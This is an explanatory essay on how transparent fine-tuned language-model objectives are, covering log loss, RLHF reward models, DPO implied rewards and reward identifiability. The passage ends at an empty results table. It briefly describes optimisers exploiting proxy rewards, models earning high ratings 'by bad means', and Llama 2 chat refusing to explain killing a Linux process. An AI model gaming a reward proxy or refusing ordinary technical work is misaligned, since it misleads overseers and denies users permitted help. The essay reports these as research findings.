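# Can a fine-tuned language model's objective be as transparent as the pretraining objective?

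## What the pretraining loss measures, and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights again, usually with far less data, until the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

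The RLHF Book course lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example of a model before fine-tuning. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to list Jeb Bush, governor of Florida, and John McCain, senator from Arizona. The continuation is plausible as text but poor as an answer.

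The pretraining objective can be written in one line, and anyone who has the model can check how close it comes to meeting that objective. Fine-tuning adds human preferences, learned scores, program checks and written rules. After fine-tuning, it is harder to establish what the training aimed at and what the model now tends to pursue. How much of the earlier clarity could be recovered depends on what made the pretraining objective clear.

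### Log loss and its four useful properties

The pretraining objective is to make the log loss small. Log loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $p$ is the model's probability and $T$ is the number of tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit.

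If a model gives the three successive tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the mean is 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that mean, which is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. The literature has several names for the loss, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) explains that they coincide because the log scores of a sequence add up to the log-likelihood of the data, and maximising that is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss.

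Four properties make the pretraining objective transparent. The most obvious is that a formula defines it completely. The formula's only inputs are the model's probabilities and the text, not anyone's opinion of good writing.

The second is that anyone with the model and some held-out text (text that was not in the training data) can measure it, and two people who use the same text will get the same number. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, note that the log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. Scoring a thousand-token document therefore requires only a thousand probabilities, and not the probability of every other document of that length. The Brier score, a quadratic alternative, includes the squared probability of every possible outcome, and there are too many possible texts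 to sum over. A 1979 theorem that Shao and colleagues cite shows that the log score is the only rule, up to rescaling, that is both local and proper (a term explained below). This convenience depends on discrete tokens. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) works in a continuous domain, where the likelihood is intractable, and has to use other scoring rules.

Third, theory identifies the best possible predictor. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected score is best only when the prediction equals the true distribution. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on models that check robots' actions, gives the short classical proof for the log score. It rests on Gibbs' inequality, which for a true distribution $q$ and any prediction $p$ reads

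$$-\sum_i q_i \log q_i \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

with equality only when $p = q$. Suppose that after some phrase the text continues with "rain" three times in four and with "snow" otherwise. A model that gives 0.75 and 0.25 averages 0.81 bits. One that hedges at 0.5 each averages 1 bit, and one that is overconfident at 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.94. Only the true frequencies reach the minimum, so the ideal predictor is the text's own distribution.

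That statement needs qualifying. Nobody can write out the distribution of natural text, so the lowest attainable loss is unknown. The proof in *TokenPB* also ranges over all functions, not just those that a given network can represent. Finally, laboratories choose which text to train on. According to the RLHF Book lecture, they gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they use. An outsider can measure log loss on any available text, but needs the developer's data mixture to measure it on the distribution the model was trained to match.

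The last property is that the loss splits into a score for each token. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. In the example above, the third token accounts for half the total loss. Shao and colleagues note that the log score gives the same loss over tokens as over whole sequences. They had to define a token-level version of the Brier score before they could train with it.

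### What a known loss leaves open

The optimum of a loss does not settle what a network has learnt before reaching it. Shao and colleagues trained models with two other strictly proper scoring rules, the Brier score and the spherical score, in place of the log score. All three rules have the same unique optimum, yet changing only the loss could substantially improve the generated text, including when LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B were fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions.

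A small calculation in the same paper suggests why. It uses 100 possible labels and a target that puts nine tenths of its probability on one label and spreads the other tenth evenly over all 100. A prediction that puts all its probability on that one label gets a log score of minus infinity, while the correct prediction gets −0.78. The Brier scores for the same two predictions are 0.802 and 0.812, and the spherical scores are 0.9010 and 0.9011. All three rules score the correct prediction highest, but they differ enormously in how much they penalize the error. Real networks always make errors somewhere, and we can't tell where from the optimum alone.

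The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so prompts unlike that text hardly affect it. Two models with equal perplexity could behave quite differently when someone tries to make them misbehave. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* remarked in passing that perplexity indicates little about what a model is useful for or how vulnerable it is.

The training task also doesn't describe the mechanism. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with people, whose brains, it argues, also learn largely by predicting what comes next. When someone sees that a tiger is about to pounce, neural circuits that nobody entirely understands produce a thought about the tiger. It is true that the person predicts the next thing, but this explains very little about how the thought is produced. The analogy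 is a reason to be wary of inferring a mechanism from a loss function, though it proves nothing about what language models compute.

Pretraining has a transparent objective, but the network it produces remains opaque in most respects. A fine-tuned model would therefore not need a transparent network to meet the same standard.

### The stages of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write good responses (demonstrations) to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to predict those responses. The formula is still log loss, and all four properties carry over. The text has changed, so the ideal predictor is now the distribution of the demonstrations.

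Demonstrations are expensive, and for many tasks people find it easier to recognise a good response than to write one. The next stage therefore uses comparisons. According to Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, workers may pick the best of several responses, rank them, or choose between two, generally under detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritise. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score $r$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

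$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A one-point lead means about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

Fitting minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's actual choice, which is $\log(1+e^{r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}})$. (Lambert and Calandra print it with the two scores exchanged, which would train the network to favour the rejected response.) This is log loss again, applied to choices instead of tokens, so a reward model's predictions of judgements are nearly as open to measurement as a pretrained model's predictions of tokens. Lambert and Calandra report that accuracy on held-out comparisons usually reaches a maximum of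 only 60–75%, where guessing would give 50%. They doubt that 100% is within reach, and they call for research into the true ceiling for different kinds of preference data. Until that ceiling is known, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is error in the model and how much is disagreement among the judges.

The larger change comes when the score stops being a prediction and becomes a goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

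$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ is the tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (the model as it stood before this step) and $\beta$ is a number that the developer picks. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the tuned model for moving its output probabilities away from the reference model's. If a response has become eight times as likely as it was, the logarithm to base 2 is 3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the charge is 0.3 points of reward.

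The penalty is there because a reward model is only a proxy for response quality. Its scores are most reliable on text similar to what the judges compared, and an unconstrained optimiser will find odd responses that score well without being good. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy reward so far that the quality it stands for falls.

Pretraining has an implicit reward, so the presence of a reward does not by itself distinguish RLHF from pretraining. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) writes the pretraining gradient in reinforcement learning notation and derives the reward implicit in cross-entropy. The reward for the token that came next is 1 divided by the model's current probability for it, and the reward for every other token is zero. A correct token with probability 0.125 therefore gets a reward of 8, and one with probability 0.5 gets a reward of 2. The dataset determines which token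 is correct, and anyone can look it up.

In RLHF, a second network computes the reward, usually once, after the response is complete. A single score for a three-hundred-token answer doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. Some developers now replace part of this reward with program checks, such as running the code a model has written, or with published rules, which make more of the signal readable.

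### Where the question came from

People discussed online the contrast between a clear pretraining objective and an unclear fine-tuning objective before there was much research on it. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a bonus lecture on the field's folklore, summarises an early contribution, the post "Simulators", which a writer using the name Janus published on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. Janus argued that a pretrained model is a simulator of its training distribution, and that older pictures of AI, as an agent with goals or an oracle that answers questions, fit it badly. In this view, the model generates the characters in its output, but none of them is its identity.

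In January 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that a fine-tuned model is still a simulator but simulates just one character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Lambert sums up the later debate as three competing hypotheses: post-training conceals a stable agent, selects one persona from many that the model already contained, or builds a default persona in a system that has no single self.

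In early 2023, commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* debated whether RLHF removes something valuable from a pretrained model. One argued that a pretrained model's output reflects a prior over the actual world, and is safe roughly to the extent that ordinary things in the world are safe. In this commenter's view, RLHF distorts that prior in ways nobody can trace, because training against toxic replies also affects the network's other abstractions, which probably aren't structured like ours. A respondent countered that most of the odd behaviour under discussion also appears after supervised fine-tuning, and that it is unclear what safety property "predict internet text" has that "predict human demonstrators" lacks. The respondent did agree that models trained with RLHF will likely produce whatever people rate highly, by bad means as well as good.

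In another branch of the same conversation, one participant wrote that a tuned model's output numbers are no longer probabilities of anything but measure some opaque "goodness", so we know what a base model was optimised for but not what a chatbot was. Someone replied that we know what both were optimised for (log loss for the base model, an estimate of reward for the chatbot), but not what either model is itself optimising. The first participant then argued that pretraining uses so much text that it is reasonable to guess the model really has become good at prediction. The same guess is riskier for a tuned model, because preference data are scarce and the raters have biases. Someone else suggested, without much optimism, that a model's goals might be extractable from how its predictions differ from the original unbiased ones.

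The distinction between what training optimises and what a model optimises seems right, and it still holds if we claim only to know what the model was optimised for. But that claim assumes access to the training objective, which outsiders mostly lacked. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed that finished chatbots were facing heavy scrutiny, including public events where people tried to break them, while developers had seldom released or rigorously evaluated their reward models, the components that encoded the values.

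Lambert and colleagues also questioned what a reward model measures. Reinforcement learning's methods come from control theory, where a cost function, such as energy use, has a definite minimum. RLHF uses the same methods but also assumes that preferences exist, that all of them can be quantified, and that a higher score means better behaviour. Human preferences drift over time, and some economists doubt that they are more than a convenient summary of habits, norms and duties. Lambert and colleagues argue that models of human preference, unlike most cost functions, do not determine an explicit best behaviour.

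*The Alignment Ceiling*, from the same year, called the practical side of the complaint objective mismatch. Developers fit a reward model, train the language model against it and then evaluate the result, and they tend to assume that success at each step carries over to the next. Lambert and Calandra argued that no one had shown this. Their best-known example is the chat version of Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it treated ending a computer program like ending a life. They grant that next-token prediction also has a mismatch, since nearly all evaluations score whole outputs while the loss is computed on individual tokens. The difference is that in RLHF, people treat a rising reward as direct proof that the model is getting better.

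### Three things that "the objective" can mean

Much of the disagreement in 2023 came from using "the objective" to mean several things. After fine-tuning, it may mean the training signal, which is whatever scores or examples the developer used to change the model. It may mean the implied reward, which is the reward that would explain the change from the reference model to the tuned model, computed from the ratio of their probabilities. Or it may mean the model's values, which are its stable tendencies to favour some outcomes over others, including in situations that training did not cover. Each could have some of the four properties of log loss.

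| | Stated in full | Measurable by outsiders | Known optimum | Splits by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining log loss | Yes | Yes, with the model and held-out text | Yes, the text's own distribution | Yes |
| Training signal | If the developer publishes it | If the developer releases the examples or the reward model | Yes for demonstrations; for a learned reward, only relative to that reward | Yes for demonstrations; usually no for rewards |
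| Implied reward | Yes, as a formula | Yes, with both models | Yes, by construction | Yes |
| Model values | No | Only in part, through behaviour or internal activity | No | No |

The obstacles to making the training signal transparent are mainly a matter of disclosure, since a developer could release every demonstration, comparison and reward model. But even a fully released reward model is a file of billions of weights, which is exact but unreadable. The KL-penalised objective has a best possible policy, but it is best according to the reward model's scores, and a reward model with 70% accuracy may rank responses in ways that the judges who supplied its training comparisons would reject.

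The implied reward's row is the easiest to fill in, which is a reason for some suspicion. Anyone with both sets of weights can compute the ratio of the two models' probabilities for any response, and because each probability is a product over tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. But the calculation gives a result for any pair of models, even if the tuning used no reward. The formula assumes that the tuned model is optimal, so even a training run that went badly wrong would get an implied reward that fits it perfectly.

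Most people who ask what a chatbot wants care about its values, but it is hardest to argue that values have any of the four properties. A document listing the values a developer intends doesn't show which values the model has. Researchers can sample a model's choices, but somebody has to pick the situations, and no equivalent of held-out text settles which situations count. A model may not even have a single stable set of values, because if fine-tuning only selects a persona, a different prompt might bring out another one with other preferences.

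## What theory says can be recovered from a tuned model

The formula for the implied reward comes from solving the KL-penalised objective exactly. It gives an answer for any pair of models, and if training reached that exact solution, the answer is the reward the developer used, up to a constant for each prompt.

### Solving the objective and inverting the solution

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation in full and credit the solution itself to earlier work. Take a single prompt $x$. The aim is to make the reward minus the KL penalty as large as possible, averaged over the tuned model's responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

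$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward term is the logarithm of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so we can move it into the denominator of the fraction. The denominator is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which gives each response a weight. These weights generally don't add up to 1. Call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide each weight by it, and the result is a proper probability distribution:

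$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reward, the reference model and $\beta$. By Gibbs' inequality, which also makes log loss a proper score, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible tuned model is therefore $\pi^*$, whose probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and rescaled.

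Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implied reward. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and $\beta$ is 1. With natural logarithms, the numbers are as follows.

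| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight before rescaling | Tuned probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The weights add up to 2.793, and the tuned model's score on the objective is the logarithm of that sum, 1.027. The unchanged reference model would score 0.7, and a model that always answered C would score only 0.39, because its KL penalty would be larger than the extra reward.

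The log ratios rise by exactly 1 from A to B and again from B to C, as the rewards do, but each log ratio is 1.027 below the corresponding reward. Tuning makes a response less likely when its reward is below a kind of average for that prompt, even if the reward is positive, as B's was. To recover the rewards themselves, we would need $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response that nobody can compute for real text.

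For most purposes the level doesn't matter. In this ideal case, the difference between two responses' scores is the difference between their rewards. Scoring a response takes one likelihood evaluation with each model, without any sampling or a judge. This takes about as little compute as measuring log loss, and anyone with both sets of weights can do it, including outsiders in the case of open model families such as Gemma and Llama.

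### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the inverted formula to train models. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the tuned model's own log ratios can serve as the scores. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

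$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is log loss on the judges' choices. Anyone with the two models and some held-out comparisons can compute it, which brings preference training closer to pretraining than a loop of sampling and scoring does.

At the start the two models are the same, so every implied reward is zero and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Suppose judges prefer one response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in the paper, the log ratios must move apart by 10, so the odds between the two responses must change by a factor of about 22,000. Spread over a 300-token response, this is a change of about 3% per token.

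The same paper proves that the method loses no generality. It treats two rewards as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal model, and each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one log ratio. The proof requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero.

### What has to be true for the log ratio to be the reward

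For this reading to be correct, training must have reached the optimum, and an outsider must have both models' probabilities, know $\beta$, and use the same reference model as the developer. The three-response example shows how the reading goes wrong when one of these conditions fails.

| Situation | Apparent gap, A to B | Apparent gap, B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition holds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
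| Training stopped with probabilities halfway to the optimum | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| The outsider assumes a β of 0.1 when it was 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The outsider has no reference model and uses the tuned model's log-probabilities alone | 0.49 | 0.59 |

A wrong $\beta$ is the mildest problem, because it rescales every reward gap by the same factor. But we can't compare the strength of two models' implied rewards without knowing $\beta$ for both.

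If a developer provides only text and no probabilities, an outsider has to estimate the reward from samples, which is much harder. Counting how often each response appears works when there are only three possible responses, but a long answer will probably never appear twice.

The reference is hard to choose in practice because most chatbots pass through several stages of training. If a developer releases only the pretrained model and the finished one, the log ratio between them adds the effect of the demonstrations to the effect of the reward, and the two can't be separated from the sum alone. Rafailov and colleagues had a similar problem in their dialogue experiment. They had no standard fine-tuned model to start from, so they trained a substitute on the preferred responses and used that as the reference.

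Training can't be assumed to reach the exact optimum either. "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compares DPO with PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for tuning language models, on a small model and an easy task. GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and the paper plots the reward each method achieved against the tuned model's KL divergence from the reference model. DPO got more reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's true scores. An exact optimum has the highest reward possible for its divergence, so the PPO models can't have reached it. Their log ratios would therefore have given a distorted picture of the reward, even though PPO had been using that reward directly.

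Developers also may not optimise exactly the objective used in the derivation. Tang, Chen and He point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) that training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled responses and often clips each log ratio at some threshold, to stop rare responses from destabilising training. Once a log ratio passes the threshold, raising it further doesn't increase the penalty. If we clip at 0.5 in the example (an unrealistically tight limit), always answering C scores 1.5 while the closed-form solution scores 1.18, so the closed form is no longer optimal. According to Tang and colleagues, more data doesn't eliminate this mismatch.

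The paper also considers errors in the reward itself. Judges compare responses from earlier models, while the reward model has to score responses from the current one. The paper bounds the resulting error in the objective by the reward model's typical error on its training data, multiplied by a coefficient that grows as the tuned model moves away from those data. The coefficient is 1 if the model hasn't moved, and about 1.3 in the example if the judges compared the reference model's responses. Even a perfect inversion recovers the reward model's scores with their mistakes, so we can use it to learn what the training pushed towards, but not what the judges would have said.

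### A dispute about whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the derivation of DPO implicitly assumes that the optimal RLHF model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. RLHF doesn't guarantee this. The optimal model's log odds between two responses are the reference model's log odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so if the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough, the optimal model will too.

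Suppose the reference model gives the worse of two answers ten times the probability of the better one, the better answer's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal tuned model still gives the worse answer 3.7 times the probability of the better one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the worse answer would stay more probable only if the reference odds in its favor exceeded 22,000 to 1. The probabilities of whole responses can easily differ by that much, if only because longer responses tend to be less probable.

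Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if this never happens in the data. Otherwise, they say, DPO optimises an advantage relative to the reference model, and training can get stuck at a point where the loss has fallen but the model still favours rejected answers. They propose adding explicit constraints that push the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one.

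The "if and only if" seems too strong for the ideal case, because the inversion formula doesn't use their assumption. In the ten-to-one example, the log ratios still differ by exactly 1. If enough judges compare the two answers and 73% choose the better one, DPO's loss is lowest when the log odds have shifted by exactly 1, which is also the RLHF solution. Both methods produce the same model, which favours the worse answer.

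The agreement is less exact with real data. Each pair of responses often has only one judgement, so the recorded preference is 100%, and a flexible enough model can keep lowering the loss by pushing the two responses' implied rewards further apart. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work finding that DPO's implied rewards overfit and tend towards infinite size.

Regardless of the theorem, the example shows that an implied reward can rank one answer above another even when the tuned model usually gives the lower-ranked one. This is because the reward describes only how tuning changed the model, while the model's answers also depend on which answers were already likely under the reference model.

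### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

The constant for each prompt is a small example of a wider problem, identifiability, which is whether the available data fit only one reward function or several equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity would remain for many kinds of data even with an unlimited supply. If two rewards would produce exactly the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them.

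Their setting is an agent that moves between states by taking actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. One change that leaves the best behaviour alone is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with zero for finished states. Then add to each step's reward the potential of the state it leads to (times a discount factor $\gamma$ for delay) and subtract the potential of the state it leaves:

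$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, a three-token answer might earn 2 points on completion and nothing before that, with no discounting. If we set the potential to 0 at the prompt, 1 after the first token and 2 after the second, the three tokens earn 1, 1 and 0. The total is still 2 because we add and subtract each intermediate potential once. If we had set the prompt's potential to 5, every answer to that prompt would have lost 5 points. This shift is the per-prompt constant from the DPO derivation.

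The implied reward can be split into token scores, but infinitely many other splits fit equally well. When a reward model scores only finished answers, a token's log ratio in the optimal tuned model measures how much that token improved the whole answer's chances of a high reward. It doesn't show that a judge preferred the token or that a reward model scored it highly.

How much we can learn about a reward from an agent's choices depends on how the agent makes them. Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent always takes a best action, we can't detect any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best. If a model always answered C, for example, we could infer only that C has the highest reward. If it answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, we can also infer the gaps between their rewards, provided that we know the reference model and $\beta$.

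The same holds for judges. If they never made mistakes, comparisons between answers would reveal only an order, while a 73% preference reveals a gap of 1. Noisy comparisons therefore carry more information than perfect ones, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. According to the paper, real people are unlikely to fit such models perfectly.

If we only want the best behaviour in the environment where we learnt the reward, most of this ambiguity is harmless, because the same behaviour is best under all the candidate rewards. In a new environment, the best behaviour can depend on which reward is right. Suppose that pressing a button leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 4 for outcome 1 and −2 for outcome 2. An agent would press the button equally often with either reward, so we can't tell from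 its behaviour which one it has. But if the button always leads to outcome 2 in a new environment, pressing it is worth 1 under the first reward and −2 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Whatever average rewards are chosen for the actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and has exactly those averages in the new environment. The result requires that rewards can vary with the outcome as well as the action.

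This problem hardly arises for a model that only writes text, since choosing a token has just one possible outcome, the text with that token added. It could arise for a model that calls tools or talks with users, because the tool's or user's reply is uncertain and its probabilities may differ between training and use. Combining observations from several environments could remove some of the ambiguity.

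Inferring a reward from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) also needs a behavioural model, which describes how an agent's reward produces its actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when that model is wrong, as any model of human behaviour will be to some degree. Most methods assume that people discount the future exponentially and are neutral about risk, but behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. An earlier experiment cited in the paper found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

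Tuned language models are easier in this respect because the closed form serves as the behavioural model. The developer also at least knows which algorithm ran and for how long, while an outsider mostly has to guess.

Skalse and Abate add that the standard of success depends on the purpose. A reward used to copy an agent's behaviour only has to help with the copying, so it doesn't matter much whether it is the true one, but finding out what the agent is trying to achieve requires the true reward or something close to it.

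### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Because so many rewards are equivalent, comparing their values directly can make equivalent rewards look very different. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), a distance that avoids this problem. It converts each reward into a standard form that potential shaping can't alter, then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of situations. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 for exactly opposed rewards.

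In the three-response example, with each response weighted equally, the fully tuned model's log ratios are at distance 0 from the true rewards, and the half-trained model's are at distance 0.07. Swapping the rewards of B and C would give a distance of 0.5.

This distance measures how close a recovered reward is to the real one, but somebody has to choose the situations it is averaged over. Two rewards can agree closely on ordinary conversation and disagree on a rare request that matters far more, and an average over ordinary conversation won't show the disagreement. The distance also requires two rewards to compare, so it is most useful in experiments where researchers know the true one.

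### Reading supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit reward, yet two papers derive its loss from inverse reinforcement learning.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss with two parts. One is the ordinary log loss on the demonstrated tokens. The other, multiplied by a number $\lambda$, ties the model's log-probabilities to a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves standard fine-tuning. In experiments on T5 and PaLM2 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters, inverse reinforcement learning mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning on the task and gave more varied answers.

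At $\lambda = 0$ the value function drops out of the loss. The reward in this framework combines the log-probabilities with the value function, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves part of the reward undetermined, which is again the ambiguity due to potential shaping.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that fine-tuning on demonstrations implicitly learns a reward for every token. Li and colleagues prove that fine-tuning and learning a reward from the demonstrations have the same objective when there is no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward. The log-probability of a token then equals its reward plus the change in value from one state to the next, so the log-probabilities are a shaped version of the reward. They would favour short answers if used directly, because every additional token lowers the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the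 log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through the same training run.

To illustrate the result, they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in an answer to an arithmetic problem about overtime pay. The recovered reward was low at the wrong digit, while most of the other tokens kept similar scores. They then trained four fine-tuned models further on the recovered reward, with no new prompts or demonstrations, and report consistent improvements on instruction-following tests. The log ratio evidently holds usable information. It is less clear that this information is a goal, because training on the reward also pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning had already moved it, which alone might explain the gains.

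The paper's guarantee that improving the recovered reward improves the true one is also weak for long answers. The guaranteed gain in true reward is the gain in recovered reward minus twice the answer's length times the largest error on any token. For a 300-token answer with a largest error of 0.01, the amount subtracted is 6 points of reward.

### An objection to all implied rewards

These equivalences are too general to show that a model pursues anything. Any probability distribution is the optimum for some reward. If the reward is the distribution's own log-probability and the objective adds a bonus for randomness, the distribution is the best policy. Any two models also have a log ratio, including two pretraining checkpoints, or a good model and a copy with noise added to its weights. Swapping the models flips the ratio's sign, which by the same reasoning would make the original model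 the result of optimising the opposite reward.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's implied reward can favor correct answers that the model itself fails to produce. The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, so that its implied reward would rank valid routes above invalid ones, and it did so for 99.3% of test pairs. But when asked to generate routes, the model never produced a valid one, even for graphs it had seen in training.

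The implied reward is based on a log ratio, so it measures relative change in probability. If a valid route's probability rises from one in a trillion to three in a trillion, its implied reward rises by 1.1 at a $\beta$ of 1, but the model will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank all correct answers above all incorrect ones by a fixed margin while its chance of producing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor.

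The objection changes what would count as evidence, but implied rewards could still be useful. A reward as complicated as the two models it came from only restates the difference between them. If a short description, such as "agrees with the user", predicted the log ratios on prompts not used to find it, we would have learnt something about what tuning did.

### Why implied rewards generalise worse than explicit ones

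Implied rewards often do badly at that kind of prediction on new text. Razin and colleagues compared them with explicit reward models, which score a response by applying a single linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds can be trained from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. Earlier studies had found that implied rewards were less accurate at ranking responses outside their training data, and it wasn't obvious why such a small difference in design should matter.

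Their simplest test used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, which they labelled as preferred, and four disagreeing ones. They then trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implied ones scored about 2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the implied rewards almost always ranked the reworded disagreement above the reworded agreement.

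The explanation is that training on one response affects other responses differently under the two kinds of reward. In an explicit reward model, raising one response's score also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which largely capture meaning. An implied reward depends on the particular tokens. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so making one wording more likely takes probability from other words that would fit there, often paraphrases.

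Razin and colleagues prove that, when responses are one token long and internal representations are frozen, an implied reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it wasn't trained on, however long training lasts, while an explicit reward can do better. Those assumptions are strong simplifications, but the pattern held in their experiments, where they trained whole networks on longer responses.

They also trained both kinds starting from six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either UltraFeedback (general chat) or RewardMATH (mathematics). The average accuracies were as follows.

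| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
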